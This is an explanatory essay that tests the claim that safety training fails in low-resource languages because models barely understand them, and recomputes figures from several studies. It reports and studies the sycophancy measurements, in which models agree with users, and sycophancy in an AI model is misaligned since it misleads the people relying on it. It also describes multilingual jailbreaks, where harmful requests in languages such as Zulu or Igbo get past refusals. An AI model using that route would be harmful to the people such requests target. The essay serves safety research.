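# Whether added safety data can help in languages a model barely understands

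## The claim and the background it needs

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. The companies that build chatbots on such models also train them to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for help building a bomb. But a model that refuses a request in English may answer it in Zulu or Igbo. Refusals tend to be least reliable in languages with little text on the internet.

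*The Language Barrier* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2024) argues that collecting more examples of refusals in those languages and training on them addresses the problem too late, because "the bottleneck of cross-lingual alignment is rooted in the pretraining stage", the earlier stage in which a model learns languages. If that is right, a model that barely understands Igbo gains little from Igbo safety examples until it has been pretrained on more Igbo text.

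### How a model learns languages and learns to refuse

Developers train a chatbot in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict each word in an enormous body of text from the words before it, and its internal numbers are adjusted slightly after each prediction. It learns languages from this same text, so it becomes able to read and write Swahili if the text contains plenty of it, but picks up only fragments if there is very little. After pretraining, the model can continue a text, but it doesn't consistently refuse any kind of request.

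The second stage uses far fewer examples. The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers collect prompts with the answers they want and train the model to reproduce those answers. For safety, they pair harmful requests with refusals. They also need harmless requests with helpful answers, because a model trained only on refusals may start refusing everything.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a person reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. Its training minimises −log σ(a − b), where a is the score of the preferred answer, b is the score of the rejected one, and σ is a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. This quantity is small when the preferred answer scores well above the other. The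 chatbot then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty for differing too much from the SFT version stops the chatbot from producing strange text that happens to score well.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same kind of comparison but no reward model. It trains the chatbot directly on pairs of answers, making the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, 2026) presents a DPO dataset in 12 European languages in which the preferred answer to a harmful prompt is always a refusal and the rejected answer always complies.

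All of these methods start from a pretrained model, and the reward model usually does too. If neither model learned Igbo in pretraining, an Igbo refusal is close to noise for both.

English dominates both pretraining and safety data. Companies rarely publish the exact mixture of languages they pretrain on, so researchers estimate it from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that supplies much of the text. A language is commonly classed as high-resource if it makes up just 1 percent of that archive, so coverage of lower-resource languages is thin. Safety data is even more skewed toward English. A survey by Röttger and colleagues, cited by Krasnodębska and colleagues, found that 113 of 144 safety datasets were in English only. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) examined 24 leading models whose makers had published a technical report. Twenty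 of the models offered wide multilingual support, but only five of the reports described safety training and adversarial testing in several languages.

### The discovery of the gap

Two groups reported the consequences in October 2023. Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4 520 harmful requests in English and in 12 other languages. In English, GPT-4 complied with fewer than 1 percent of them. But 79 percent of the requests drew a harmful answer in at least one of four languages with little digital text (Zulu, Scots Gaelic, Hmong and Guarani). Combining the languages raises the figure; for Zulu alone it was 53 percent.

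In *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) had native speakers translate 315 harmful prompts into nine languages. ChatGPT gave unsafe answers to an average of 4.3 percent of the prompts in Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese, and 14.9 percent in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese.

These are old models, and part of the gap has since closed. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru, 2026) describes a 2026 replication by Marx and Dunaiski on newer commercial systems. A single translated request mostly no longer produced a harmful answer, but longer conversations in the same languages still did at rates between about 42 and 71 percent, depending on the model and the language.

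### What "low-resource" means

Researchers call a language low-resource when it has little digital text, but they have never agreed on how little, or on what to count. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024) examined 150 papers that use the term and found definitions based on politics and money, the number of speakers and experts, the available data and tools, and how much say a community has in the technology. Massoud and Ahmadi (2026), in *ABAQUS*, searched the titles and abstracts of the main archive of language-technology papers and found the label, or something close to it, applied to 1,073 languages, including some with a few hundred speakers and some with over a billion.

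In safety research, this disagreement affects which languages a result covers. Shen and colleagues took their categories from *No Language Left Behind* (2022), a Meta translation project that counts a language as low-resource if it has fewer than a million translated sentence pairs. That rule groups Urdu, the national language of Pakistan, with Kamba, a Kenyan language that neither Google nor Microsoft supported for translation at the time. Deng and colleagues set the threshold at 0.1 percent of Common Crawl, as did Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*. Krasnodębska and colleagues, who compared European languages, counted Polish as low-resource.

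| Study | How it sorts languages | Counted as low-resource | Counted as better resourced |
|---|---|---|---|
| *No Language Left Behind*, followed by Shen and colleagues | Fewer than a million translated sentence pairs | Urdu, Kamba, Igbo, Javanese | Polish, Swahili, Zulu, Bengali |
| Deng and colleagues | Below 0.1 percent of Common Crawl | Bengali, Swahili, Javanese | Thai, Arabic, Chinese |
| Aziz and colleagues | Below 0.1 percent of Common Crawl | Swahili, Yoruba, Khmer | Polish, Hindi, Thai |
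| Yong and colleagues, 2023 | Six-class scale of available data | Zulu, Scots Gaelic, Guarani | Bengali, Thai, Hindi |
| Krasnodębska and colleagues | Grouping within 12 European languages | Polish, Czech, Latvian | English, German, Portuguese |

Zulu, which had the highest single-language figure in the 2023 GPT-4 test, is a high-resource language by the translation project's rule. Bengali is classed as low-, middle- or high-resource depending on the study. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, objected to earlier work that had used Polish and Thai to represent less-resourced languages. On the six-class scale (0 to 5), Polish is at 4 and Thai at 3, while Yoruba is at 2 and Tajik and Bashkir are at 1.

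These rules count sentence pairs or web pages, but the claim is about whether a model can work out what a prompt asks. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) came closer to measuring this in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*. They gave ten models harmful requests in seven languages and asked for a one-sentence English summary instead of an answer. Four small open models captured the goal of 99 percent of the English requests and 82 percent of the Hindi ones, but only 27 percent of the Lao ones and 10 percent of the Igbo ones.

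Small open models seem to barely understand Igbo and Lao. Swahili and Haitian Creole, at 44 and 48 percent, are borderline. That description doesn't fit the four commercial models in the same test for any of the seven languages, since they recovered about three quarters of the requests even in Igbo. Polish makes up more than 1 percent of Common Crawl, so it is a poor test of the claim however a study labels it.

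### The argument in four premises

Shen and colleagues do not number their steps, but the case for putting pretraining first needs four premises:

1. In these languages, models both understand less and answer harmful requests more often.
2. Safety examples in such a language change little.
3. The reason is weak comprehension and not a lack of safety examples.
4. More pretraining text in the language would make safety examples work.

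The conclusion is that effort should go to pretraining before it goes to safety data.

For the first premise, Shen and colleagues gave GPT-4 harmful prompts in nine high-resource and nine low-resource languages and sorted the replies into harmful answers, refusals and irrelevant text. They report a following rate, which is the share of all replies that are harmful answers or refusals, and a harmful rate, which is the share of harmful answers once irrelevant replies are excluded.

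In the high-resource languages, GPT-4 had following rates of 98 to 100 percent and harmful rates of 0 to 2 percent. In the low-resource languages, its following rates were 65 to 82 percent and its harmful rates were 25 to 38 percent. In Igbo, it had a following rate of 72 percent and a harmful rate of 38 percent, so every hundred prompts produced about 27 harmful answers, 45 refusals and 28 replies that didn't address the prompt.

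The Igbo figures also show a difficulty with the premise. A model that understood nothing of a language would be useless to someone seeking harmful help, and its replies would be classed as irrelevant. The argument therefore requires a model that understands enough to give a harmful answer but too little for refusal training to work. Such a level of understanding may exist, but this has to be shown.

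The second premise comes from an experiment by Shen and colleagues, who trained an open model on translated safety examples and saw much smaller improvements in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones.

The third premise is an inference from that finding and is less secure. In the body of their paper, Shen and colleagues write that the problem "possibly" originates in scarce pretraining data. Safety examples can also fail for other reasons, such as bad translation. Onuoha and colleagues describe a project that translated and checked Hausa and Swahili material in the same way. The Swahili comfortably met the project's quality threshold, but some of the Hausa fell below it. Hausa is one of the languages Shen and colleagues used to train their model, so at least some of their weak results could come from weak examples.

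The fourth premise is a prediction that researchers can test fairly directly by giving a model more text in a language, repeating the same safety training, and comparing the results.

Even if all four premises hold, the conclusion also requires that there is enough text in the language to collect and that there is no cheaper option, such as safety data in a related language that the model handles well.

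The claim is still cited. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 studies, cites Shen and colleagues for the link between safety failures and uneven pretraining. But its list of causes also includes a shortage of preference data written in the languages themselves. The argument above holds only if uneven pretraining coverage is the limiting factor, and the review does not try to rank the causes.

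### The rival explanation

The other explanation is that the model understands the request well enough but never learned to refuse in that language. This explanation dates back to the discovery of the gap. Deng and colleagues wrote in 2023 that models acquire their multilingual ability in pretraining and that later safety training fails to regulate it. Yong and colleagues gave the same explanation for GPT-4 and called it "mismatched generalization", meaning that a model's skills extend to domains that its safety training didn't cover.

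Their best evidence was that many of GPT-4's replies in low-resource languages, when translated back into English, were coherent, on topic and harmful. It is hard to see how a model could produce those without understanding the question. The same test also partly supports the comprehension account, because about two thirds of the replies in Hmong and in Guarani were unclear, and some came from plain misreadings, such as taking a request for a computer script to be about a script for a play.

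Aziz and colleagues make the rival case most clearly. They tested three open models in 23 languages and found that refusals of harmful prompts fell from 88 percent in high-resource languages to 44 percent in low-resource ones, while the models still answered most harmless prompts. They point out that an outside observer cannot tell whether a model failed to recognise a harmful request or recognised it and answered anyway. They argue from measurements inside the models that many of the failures are of the second kind. This explanation differs slightly from a simple lack of teaching because it places the fault in the link between recognising harm and refusing, but both imply that the model already has much of what it needs.

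If the model lacks only the habit of refusing, a modest amount of decent safety data in the language should help without further pretraining. If it lacks comprehension, the same data should do little until the model has read more of the language. A failed attempt at safety training does not settle the matter alone, because the examples may have been poor. Success in a language the model demonstrably cannot read would be much harder to reconcile with the comprehension explanation.

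Both could also be right about different languages. *Minionese* (2026), a benchmark and study of multilingual safety, reports that harmfulness can be detected inside the models it examined for all but the very lowest-resource languages. If that holds more widely, a shortage of refusal training may explain most of the gap in a language like Swahili, and weak comprehension may do so only in the very lowest-resource languages.

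## What it means for a model to barely understand a language

To handle a harmful request in Igbo well, a chatbot has to work out what the prompt asks, recognise that it is harmful, and refuse. To be of any use to Igbo speakers, it must also write sensible answers to harmless requests. A model usually has all four abilities (comprehension, harm recognition, refusal and writing) in English, but in languages with little text it can have some without the others.

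In the summarising test that Nawal and colleagues ran, the models also had to label each request as harmful or safe. The four small open models captured the goal of only 10 percent of the Igbo requests but labelled 33 percent harmful. Most of the requests they labelled harmful were therefore ones they hadn't understood, perhaps because they recognised a word or two. When they did grasp the goal, they labelled 72 percent of the requests harmful, compared with 67 percent in English. The models seem to recognise harm in Igbo about as well as in English when they understand the request, although the few Igbo requests they understood were probably the easiest.

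A model that understands a harmful request won't necessarily refuse it. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) tested assistants that process images as well as text, and found that they refused 50 percent of the harmful requests they understood and 24 percent of those they didn't understand. The study didn't compare languages.

### Three imagined models

Suppose someone asks three models, in Igbo, how to break into a neighbour's house.

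If someone asks in Igbo for help with a burglary, a model that understands no Igbo at all may copy the prompt, drift into another language or produce unrelated text, none of which helps them. In *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (Oppong, Sahil and colleagues, 2026), native speakers described this kind of output from four open models. In Twi, a language of Ghana, one model copied prompts and inserted Bible verses, and another switched into French, Wolof and Yoruba.

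Safety examples could still change this model's behaviour, but only crudely. It could learn to answer anything that looks like Igbo with a stock refusal. It would then score very well on a test of harmful prompts, but it would also refuse harmless requests, such as one for a soup recipe. Its refusal selectivity, the refusal rate on harmful prompts minus the rate on harmless ones, would stay at zero.

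Another model understands Igbo but cannot write it. It may produce broken Igbo, or it may answer in English, which is nearly as useful to anyone with a translation tool. When Nawal and colleagues translated requests into Igbo and Swahili, the small open models wrote 71 percent of their answers in English. Safety examples should help here, because the model can already tell which requests to refuse and needs only one memorised sentence to refuse them.

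The last model reads and writes Igbo well but never learned to refuse in it, so it gives the burglar fluent instructions. Safety examples should help this kind of model most. Oppong and colleagues show a real case in Swahili, where a version of Mistral, an open model, complied with a harmful request in coherent, grammatical sentences.

None of these three models has the partial understanding that the comprehension explanation needs. A model with partial understanding might be asked for a letter from a bank, to be used to trick pensioners out of their savings. If it understands the request for a letter but misses the part about the pensioners, it will write the letter. Poor comprehension causes this harmful answer, and more examples of refusals would do little good because the model can't distinguish this request from one for an ordinary letter.

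A model may understand some prompts in a language and miss others, and the share it understands depends on the model as well as the language. In the summarising test, Llama-3.1-8B captured 76 percent of the Swahili requests and 15 percent of the Lao ones, while Qwen-2.5-14B captured 42 percent in Swahili and 68 percent in Lao. A list of low-resource languages therefore can't show which languages a given model barely understands.

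### What the GPT-4 figures count

The best-known figures on this subject come from GPT-4 as it was in 2023. Shen and colleagues translated harmful English prompts by machine, translated GPT-4's replies back into English, and had GPT-4 itself sort them. Written as formulas, their two rates are:

Harmful rate = harmful answers ÷ (harmful answers + refusals)

Following rate = 1 − (irrelevant replies ÷ all replies)

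In Hausa, GPT-4 had a following rate of 76 percent and a harmful rate of 32 percent. Out of 100 prompts, 76 drew relevant replies and 24 drew irrelevant ones. The harmful rate applies only to the 76 relevant replies, so about 24 of them were harmful (32 percent of 76) and the other 52 were refusals. The same arithmetic gives the last three columns for the other languages.

| Language | Harmful rate (%) | Following rate (%) | Harmful answers per 100 prompts | Refusals per 100 | Irrelevant replies per 100 |
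|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Igbo | 38 | 72 | 27 | 45 | 28 |
| Javanese | 34 | 79 | 27 | 52 | 21 |
| Hausa | 32 | 76 | 24 | 52 | 24 |
| Maori | 32 | 74 | 24 | 50 | 26 |
| Luo | 28 | 75 | 21 | 54 | 25 |
| Kamba | 28 | 65 | 18 | 47 | 35 |
| Urdu | 27 | 72 | 19 | 53 | 28 |
| Armenian | 26 | 82 | 21 | 61 | 18 |
| Halh Mongolian | 25 | 72 | 18 | 54 | 28 |
| Average | 30 | 74 | 22 | 52 | 26 |

The averages don't match the paper's introduction, which gives 35 percent harmful and 80 percent relevant. The introduction also describes the 35 percent as a share of the responses, but the harmful rate excludes irrelevant ones. Harmful responses average 22 percent of all responses, which is still far above the figure for any high-resource language, so the gap remains under either measure.

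The choice of rate changes how languages compare. GPT-4's harmful rate was slightly higher in Kamba than in Armenian, but out of 100 prompts it gave 18 harmful answers in Kamba and 21 in Armenian. The Kamba count is lower because more than a third of the replies there were irrelevant, not because GPT-4 refused more often.

Many later studies report the attack success rate, the share of all harmful prompts that receive an unsafe answer. Failing to understand a prompt lowers this rate just as refusing does. If a model gives 95 irrelevant replies, four refusals and one harmful answer, its attack success rate is 1 percent, about the same as GPT-4's in German. Its harmful rate is 20 percent, but that is based on only five relevant replies. Studies should report all three outcomes as shares of all prompts.

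In *TukaBench*, Akinode, Li and colleagues (2026) did this for 16 models in English and six African languages. On average, harmful answers rose only from 15.8 percent of replies in English to 17.2 percent in the African languages. Refusals fell from 78 to 63 percent, and irrelevant replies, which neither helped nor refused, rose from 6 to 20 percent. If the irrelevant replies are left out, as in the formula above, the same averages give a harmful rate of 17 percent in English and 22 percent in the African languages.

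The attack success rate can be misleading, as it is for GPT-3.5, the oldest model in the group. Its rate was 40 percent in English and 38 percent in the African languages, which makes it look slightly safer in the latter. But its refusals dropped from 56 to 18 percent, and its off-target replies rose from 4 to 44 percent. Models can also give off-target replies for reasons other than incomprehension. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave them to 22 percent of the English prompts, though it plainly understands English.

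Nawal and colleagues have more direct evidence that a model can seem safe because it doesn't understand. They gave models a harmful request with the address of a web page that would help carry it out, and examined the answers models gave after fetching the page. In the small open models, harmful answers fell from 64 percent in English to 53 percent across Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole. Refusals stayed at about a quarter, while unusable answers rose from 8 to 22 percent.

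They also checked each request against the summarising test, leaving out requests to reproduce copyrighted text. On requests the small models had understood, the share of harmful answers was about the same as in English (71 percent against 68). It fell only on requests the models had not understood, from 64 to 54 percent. It probably stayed that high because the model had a page of harmful instructions in English in front of it and could repeat them without understanding the question.

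### Measuring comprehension separately

To find out whether models give more unsafe answers in languages they understand poorly, researchers need a measure of comprehension that doesn't depend on what a model refuses. One option is a reading test such as *The Belebele Benchmark* (2023), which has 900 questions about short passages, available in 122 language variants. Each question has four possible answers, one of them correct. The model only has to choose an answer, so poor writing doesn't count against it.

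A model that guesses every answer scores about 25 percent on average, but on 900 questions luck could put its score anywhere from about 22 to 28 percent. Scores just above 25 percent are therefore very weak evidence that a model understands the language. A score of 40 percent is well above chance but still poor. If the model knows some answers and guesses the rest, the share it knows is (40 − 25) ÷ (100 − 25), or one fifth.

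Researchers also translate tests of general knowledge, such as exam questions in medicine or law. A wrong answer on these tests is harder to interpret, because the model may understand the question in Igbo but not know the medicine. The useful measure is how much lower the model scores than it does on the same questions in English.

Matching a sentence with its translation can test a model's understanding without requiring it to know facts or write text. Researchers take a sentence in Igbo, compare the model's internal representation of it with those of, say, 100 English sentences, and check whether the closest one is the translation. Random guessing would be right 1 percent of the time. But a name or number that appears in both sentences can be enough to match them, so a good score may overstate how much of the sentence the model understands.

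These tests usually rely on ordinary, harmless text, so a model could do well on passages about geography and still miss the slang in a request about drugs. The summarising test avoids this problem because it uses the harmful requests themselves. However, it has no fixed chance level, and it needs another model to judge whether each summary is correct.

Chance levels matter for safety tests too. In *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested six open models on ready-made replies to keep poor writing from distorting the results. They gave each model a user's opinion and two replies, one agreeing and one disagreeing or refusing. They then calculated which reply the model gave a higher average probability per token, so that longer replies weren't at a disadvantage.

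In high-resource languages, the models preferred the agreeing reply 21 to 37 percent of the time. In five languages that are nearly absent from most training after pretraining, including Khmer, Lao and Burmese, they preferred it 35 to 57 percent of the time. Shah and colleagues describe this as a collapse of safety training, but incomprehension would also produce much of the rise, because a model that could read neither reply would pick the agreeing one about 50 percent of the time. Incomprehension doesn't explain everything, since several models passed 70 percent on dangerous topics in languages such as Khmer and Lao. The method doesn't require a model to write in the language, but the results still depend on how well the model understands it.

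### Errors from translation and automatic judges

Most of these studies machine-translate English prompts, and machine translation is least reliable in the languages they want to test. In *LinguaSafe*, Ning, Gu and colleagues (2025) checked samples of safety prompts that a language model had translated and found errors in 71 percent of the Bengali ones and 36 percent of the Malay ones. Automatic correction followed by human revision cut these figures to 12 and 3 percent. Not every error destroys a prompt's meaning, but when one does, even a model that reads Bengali well will give an irrelevant reply.

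In the GPT-4 experiment this could happen twice, because Shen and colleagues translated both the prompts and the replies. A sensible Hausa refusal would count as irrelevant if its translation was nonsense. They acknowledge the noise from translation and say they couldn't afford a high-quality human evaluation. Some of the 24 irrelevant Hausa replies may therefore result from translation errors, but the published rates don't show how many.

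Bad translation does not seem to explain why small models understand so little Igbo. Nawal and colleagues repeated their calculation using only the requests that passed their strictest automatic checks on translation quality, and the share the small models understood rose only from 10 to 14 percent. This is good evidence but not quite proof, because no native speaker checked the translated requests.

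The judges that sort the replies also make mistakes. Akinode and colleagues compared GPT-4.1's labels with the majority view of three native speakers, who sorted replies into harmful answers, refusals and off-target text. The labels matched for 80 percent of the Swahili replies, 58 percent of the Igbo and 57 percent of the Amharic. Labels picked at random would match about 33 percent of the time. Overall, two newer judges matched the speakers on 68 and 70 percent of replies, compared with 65 percent for GPT-4.1.

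Even in well-resourced languages, automatic judges identify harmful answers less reliably than refusals. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) used prompts in English, Chinese and Spanish. Its two automatic judges matched the human label for refusal on 182 and 183 of 185 replies, and the label for harmful help on 178 and 177. In an earlier pilot, switching from one judge to the other raised the measured share of harmful answers from 6 to 17 percent on the same replies from the same model. The judges probably differed in how detailed an answer had to be to count as harmful. Small differences between studies therefore mean little unless the studies used the same judge.

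Simpler judges can make more predictable mistakes. *LSR* (Faruna, 2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash with 14 harmful prompts in each of four West African languages. Its scoring program searched for English refusal phrases and treated any reply under 20 words as a likely refusal. It could therefore count a proper refusal in Yoruba as compliance and a short nonsensical reply as a refusal. The reported refusal rate fell from about 90 percent in English to between 35 and 55 percent in the West African languages, but the size of the drop is very uncertain because of this scoring and the small number of prompts.

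A better scoring guide helps with some of this. *AfriGuard* (2026), which covers African languages, has its judge look for evidence that a reply recognised the danger. A reply that is harmless only because it is incoherent, off topic or in the wrong language gets a low safety score. But a judge still has to read the language well enough to apply the rule.

### How much of the first premise holds

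The first premise was that models both understand less in these languages and answer harmful requests more often. Weaker comprehension is well supported for small open models in Igbo, Lao, Swahili and Haitian Creole, and lower refusal rates are well established in many languages with little text. But harmful answers don't always become more common. They rose sharply for GPT-4 in 2023, hardly rose on average in the *TukaBench* results, and fell in the small models that Nawal and colleagues tested. The premise would be better supported if it were about fewer refusals instead of more harmful answers.

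Even when weak comprehension and unsafe answers occur together, one need not cause the other. A language with little text on the internet usually has little safety data too. A model may understand Igbo poorly because its training data contained little Igbo, and fail to refuse harmful requests in Igbo because that data contained no Igbo refusals. Zhou and colleagues list these as separate possible causes of the patterns they found and say their experiment cannot distinguish between them.

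Another candidate is how finely a model splits words. Models break text into pieces before processing it, and they tend to break words from rare languages into more pieces. Shah and colleagues found that some models agreed with the user more in languages whose words were more fragmented. They call this evidence causal, but it is a correlation across languages, and the languages with the most fragmented words also tend to be the ones the models were trained on least.

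Across six open models, Nawal and colleagues found that better comprehension of a language went with more harmful answers (a correlation of 0.42, where 1 would be a perfect match). In four commercial models, it went with fewer (−0.39), but with so few models and languages, that could be chance. Both results make sense if a model must understand a language to give a harmful answer as well as to refuse.

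Comparing only the requests a model understood is more informative. In the commercial models, again leaving out copyright requests, harmful answers to understood requests rose from 48 percent in English to 67 percent in the four lower-resource languages. Something besides a failure to understand the request must have contributed to the rise. The comparison is imperfect because a model may capture the goal in a summary and still lose part of it when answering. An experiment that improved a model's comprehension of a language without changing its safety data would separate the explanations.

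## The 2024 experiments behind the claim

Shen and colleagues kept the model's pretraining fixed, gave it the same safety examples in ten languages, and compared how much its safety improved in each. It improved more in high-resource languages, and the claim that pretraining is the bottleneck rests mainly on that result.

### How they trained and tested the models

Shen and colleagues used LLaMA-2-7B, an open model from Meta with about seven billion adjustable numbers. Meta released a base version, which had only been pretrained, and a chat version, which Meta had also trained to be helpful and refuse harmful requests. The researchers trained the base version themselves and tested the official chat version for comparison.

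The researchers took their safety examples from HH-RLHF, an English dataset in which each prompt has two answers and a record of which one a person preferred. They machine-translated the examples into four other high-resource languages (Chinese, Spanish, Portuguese and French) and five low-resource ones (Hausa, Igbo, Kamba, Urdu and Halh Mongolian). Every language therefore had the same examples.

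They first ran SFT on the preferred answers from all ten languages mixed together. Then they trained a single reward model on the translated pairs from all ten languages and used it for 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning, starting from the SFT model. In separate runs, they trained on one language at a time.

For testing they used a different set of harmful prompts, with the same translation and sorting procedure as in their GPT-4 experiment.

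### Harmful rates before and after training

Before safety training, the base model had an average harmful rate of 77.4 percent in the high-resource languages and 80.4 percent in the low-resource ones. SFT on the mixture reduced these to 57.4 and 70.6 percent.

| Language | Base model (%) | SFT on the mixture (%) | Reinforcement learning (%) | Official chat model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 86 | 52 | 63 | 30 |
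| Chinese | 76 | 59 | 69 | 43 |
| Spanish | 79 | 54 | 64 | 36 |
| Portuguese | 76 | 60 | 65 | 35 |
| French | 70 | 62 | 69 | 34 |
| High-resource average | 77.4 | 57.4 | 66.0 | 35.6 |
| Halh Mongolian | 83 | 73 | 75 | 64 |
| Kamba | 74 | 73 | 78 | 44 |
| Igbo | 82 | 70 | 79 | 69 |
| Hausa | 89 | 69 | 78 | 49 |
| Urdu | 74 | 68 | 80 | 59 |
| Low-resource average | 80.4 | 70.6 | 78.0 | 57.0 |

SFT therefore lowered the harmful rate by 20.0 points in the high-resource languages and 9.8 points in the low-resource ones. The corresponding reductions from the base model were 11.4 and 2.4 points for the model after reinforcement learning, and 41.8 and 23.4 points for Meta's chat model.

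The January 2024 preprint gives different reductions in several places. Its table of improvements lists 23.0, 14.4 and 44.8 points for the high-resource languages, each exactly 3.0 too high because the calculation starts from 80.4, the low-resource group's starting rate, instead of 77.4. The accompanying text has the reverse mistake. It describes the low-resource reductions as less than 7 points for SFT and zero for reinforcement learning, which fits a starting rate of 77.4 instead of 80.4. Both mistakes make the gap between the groups look wider than it was. Shen and colleagues' abstract in the ACL proceedings that August still describes the improvement in lower-resource languages as "minimal".

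With the arithmetic corrected, SFT still helped the high-resource group about twice as much as the low-resource group. But the results varied widely within each group. SFT reduced the harmful rate by 20 points in Hausa, more than in Chinese (17), Portuguese (16) or French (8). The reduction was 12 points in Igbo and only 6 in Urdu, which has far more text online than Igbo does. If comprehension set the limit, one would expect Urdu to have gained more.

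English, with a reduction of 34 points, also raises the high-resource average. It was the only language whose training examples weren't machine-translated, so it's a poor comparison for the other nine. Without English, the average reduction in the high-resource group falls from 20.0 to 16.5 points, and the difference between the groups shrinks from 10.2 to 6.7.

Some of this variation is probably noise. The base model gave a relevant reply to only about a quarter of the low-resource prompts, and the harmful rate is calculated only from those replies. If there were 500 test prompts in each language, chance could shift the measured reduction in a single low-resource language by about 10 points either way, and the average over all five by about 5. The Hausa reduction and the group's average reduction under SFT would be too large to explain by chance, but chance could explain the 2.4-point reduction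 after reinforcement learning and any ranking of Igbo above Urdu.

### Training on one language at a time

Safety training on a mixture of ten languages might fail in Kamba because the other nine crowd it out. Shen and colleagues tried to rule this out by training on single languages, and they report full results for English and Kamba.

SFT on English alone halved the harmful rate in English, from 86 to 43 percent, but did little in other languages. The rate fell by 8 points in Chinese and Portuguese and by 6 in Spanish, but rose by 6 in French. The low-resource average barely changed from 80.4 percent. The preprint gives the new average as 81.6 percent, which is slightly worse, but the five rates listed beside it average 79.6 percent, which is slightly better.

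SFT on Kamba alone did not reduce the harmful rate in Kamba, which went from 74 to 75 percent. After reinforcement learning on Kamba alone, the rate was 78 percent. These results come closer than any others in the paper to showing that safety examples in a barely understood language don't help at all. But Kamba is only one language, and an extreme choice. It has so little translated text that the program that produced the training examples may have handled it no better than LLaMA-2 did.

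Training LLaMA-2 to refuse in English did not make it refuse more in French, even though it reads French far better than Kamba. So in this experiment, refusals could fail to carry over to a language for some reason besides weak comprehension. Perhaps the training was too light to teach a general habit of refusing and taught only a habit tied to English wording.

### The reward model that guessed

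Reinforcement learning did worse than SFT, and Shen and colleagues looked for the reason in the reward model. They measured how often it scored the preferred answer in a pair above the other. It did so for 63.3 percent of pairs in the high-resource languages and 49.4 percent in the low-resource ones, the latter about what random scoring would achieve. An additional training technique meant to strengthen reward models raised these figures only to 65.9 and 49.9 percent.

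A reward like that cannot teach a model to refuse. Suppose a chatbot has only two possible answers to a prompt, a refusal with score r and a harmful answer with score h. Let β be the strength of the penalty for moving away from the SFT model. If training reaches the best balance between a high score and a small penalty, the result is:

New odds of refusing = old odds × exp((r − h) ÷ β)

Say the chatbot starts out refusing half the time and β is 1. On a prompt where the refusal scores one point higher, the chance of refusing rises to 73 percent. On a prompt where the reward model wrongly scores the refusal one point lower, the chance drops to 27 percent. If the reward model is right half the time, the two kinds of prompt are equally common, so the average stays at 50 percent. In practice the chatbot would also pick up any habits that happened to score higher, such as giving longer answers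 or using particular words.

Accuracy measures only which answer scored higher, not by how much. A reward model that is right half the time could still be useful if the gaps between its scores were much larger when it was right than when it was wrong, but nothing in the paper suggests that this was true here.

Shen and colleagues attribute the failure to pretraining, reasoning that a reward model built on LLaMA knows too little about these languages to judge answers in them. That is plausible, but bad translation would produce the same score of about 50 percent. If the translation program turned both answers to a Kamba prompt into nonsense, no judge could tell which was better, however well it knew Kamba. Asking native speakers to choose between the translated answers would be a cheap way to check. If they also scored about 50 percent, the fault would lie in the data.

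The reward model can't fully explain why reinforcement learning failed. This stage started from the SFT model and raised the harmful rate from 57.4 to 66.0 percent in the high-resource languages and from 70.6 to 78.0 percent in the low-resource ones, undoing 8.6 and 7.4 points of progress. The damage was about the same in both groups, although the reward model was right nearly two thirds of the time in the high-resource group.

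Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues (2026) draw a much broader conclusion from these accuracy figures in *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails*, a position paper based on a review of 207 studies. They write that reward models achieve only 49 to 50 percent accuracy in low-resource languages, "rendering post-hoc alignment structurally ineffective", and their slides for the paper describe the reward as a coin flip. The numbers match the 49.4 and 49.9 percent that Shen and colleagues measured on one small base model with one set of machine translations, which is too narrow a test to show much about reward models in general.

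Meta's chat model is a counterexample from the same experiments. Meta trained it from the same base model with reinforcement learning, and this post-training lowered the harmful rate in the low-resource languages by 23.4 points. Nobody outside Meta knows which languages its safety data covered, so the improvement may have carried over from English.

### Harmful answers per 100 prompts

The harmful rate excludes irrelevant replies, which matters because most of the base model's replies were irrelevant. The model's following rate averaged 33.0 percent in the high-resource languages and 24.8 percent in the low-resource ones.

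As with GPT-4, multiplying the two rates gives the number of harmful answers per 100 prompts. For the official chat model in the high-resource languages, 35.6 percent of 90.8 is about 32. The table below shows the results of this calculation for the published averages. Shen and colleagues don't report these counts, so they are approximate, but calculating them for each language and then averaging changes none of the harmful counts by more than half an answer.

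| Model | Languages | Following rate (%) | Harmful answers per 100 prompts | Refusals per 100 | Irrelevant replies per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | High-resource | 33.0 | 26 | 7 | 67 |
| Base model | Low-resource | 24.8 | 20 | 5 | 75 |
| SFT on the mixture | High-resource | 37.8 | 22 | 16 | 62 |
| SFT on the mixture | Low-resource | 28.2 | 20 | 8 | 72 |
| Reinforcement learning | High-resource | 33.8 | 22 | 11 | 66 |
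| Reinforcement learning | Low-resource | 23.6 | 18 | 5 | 76 |
| Official chat model | High-resource | 90.8 | 32 | 58 | 9 |
| Official chat model | Low-resource | 36.8 | 21 | 16 | 63 |

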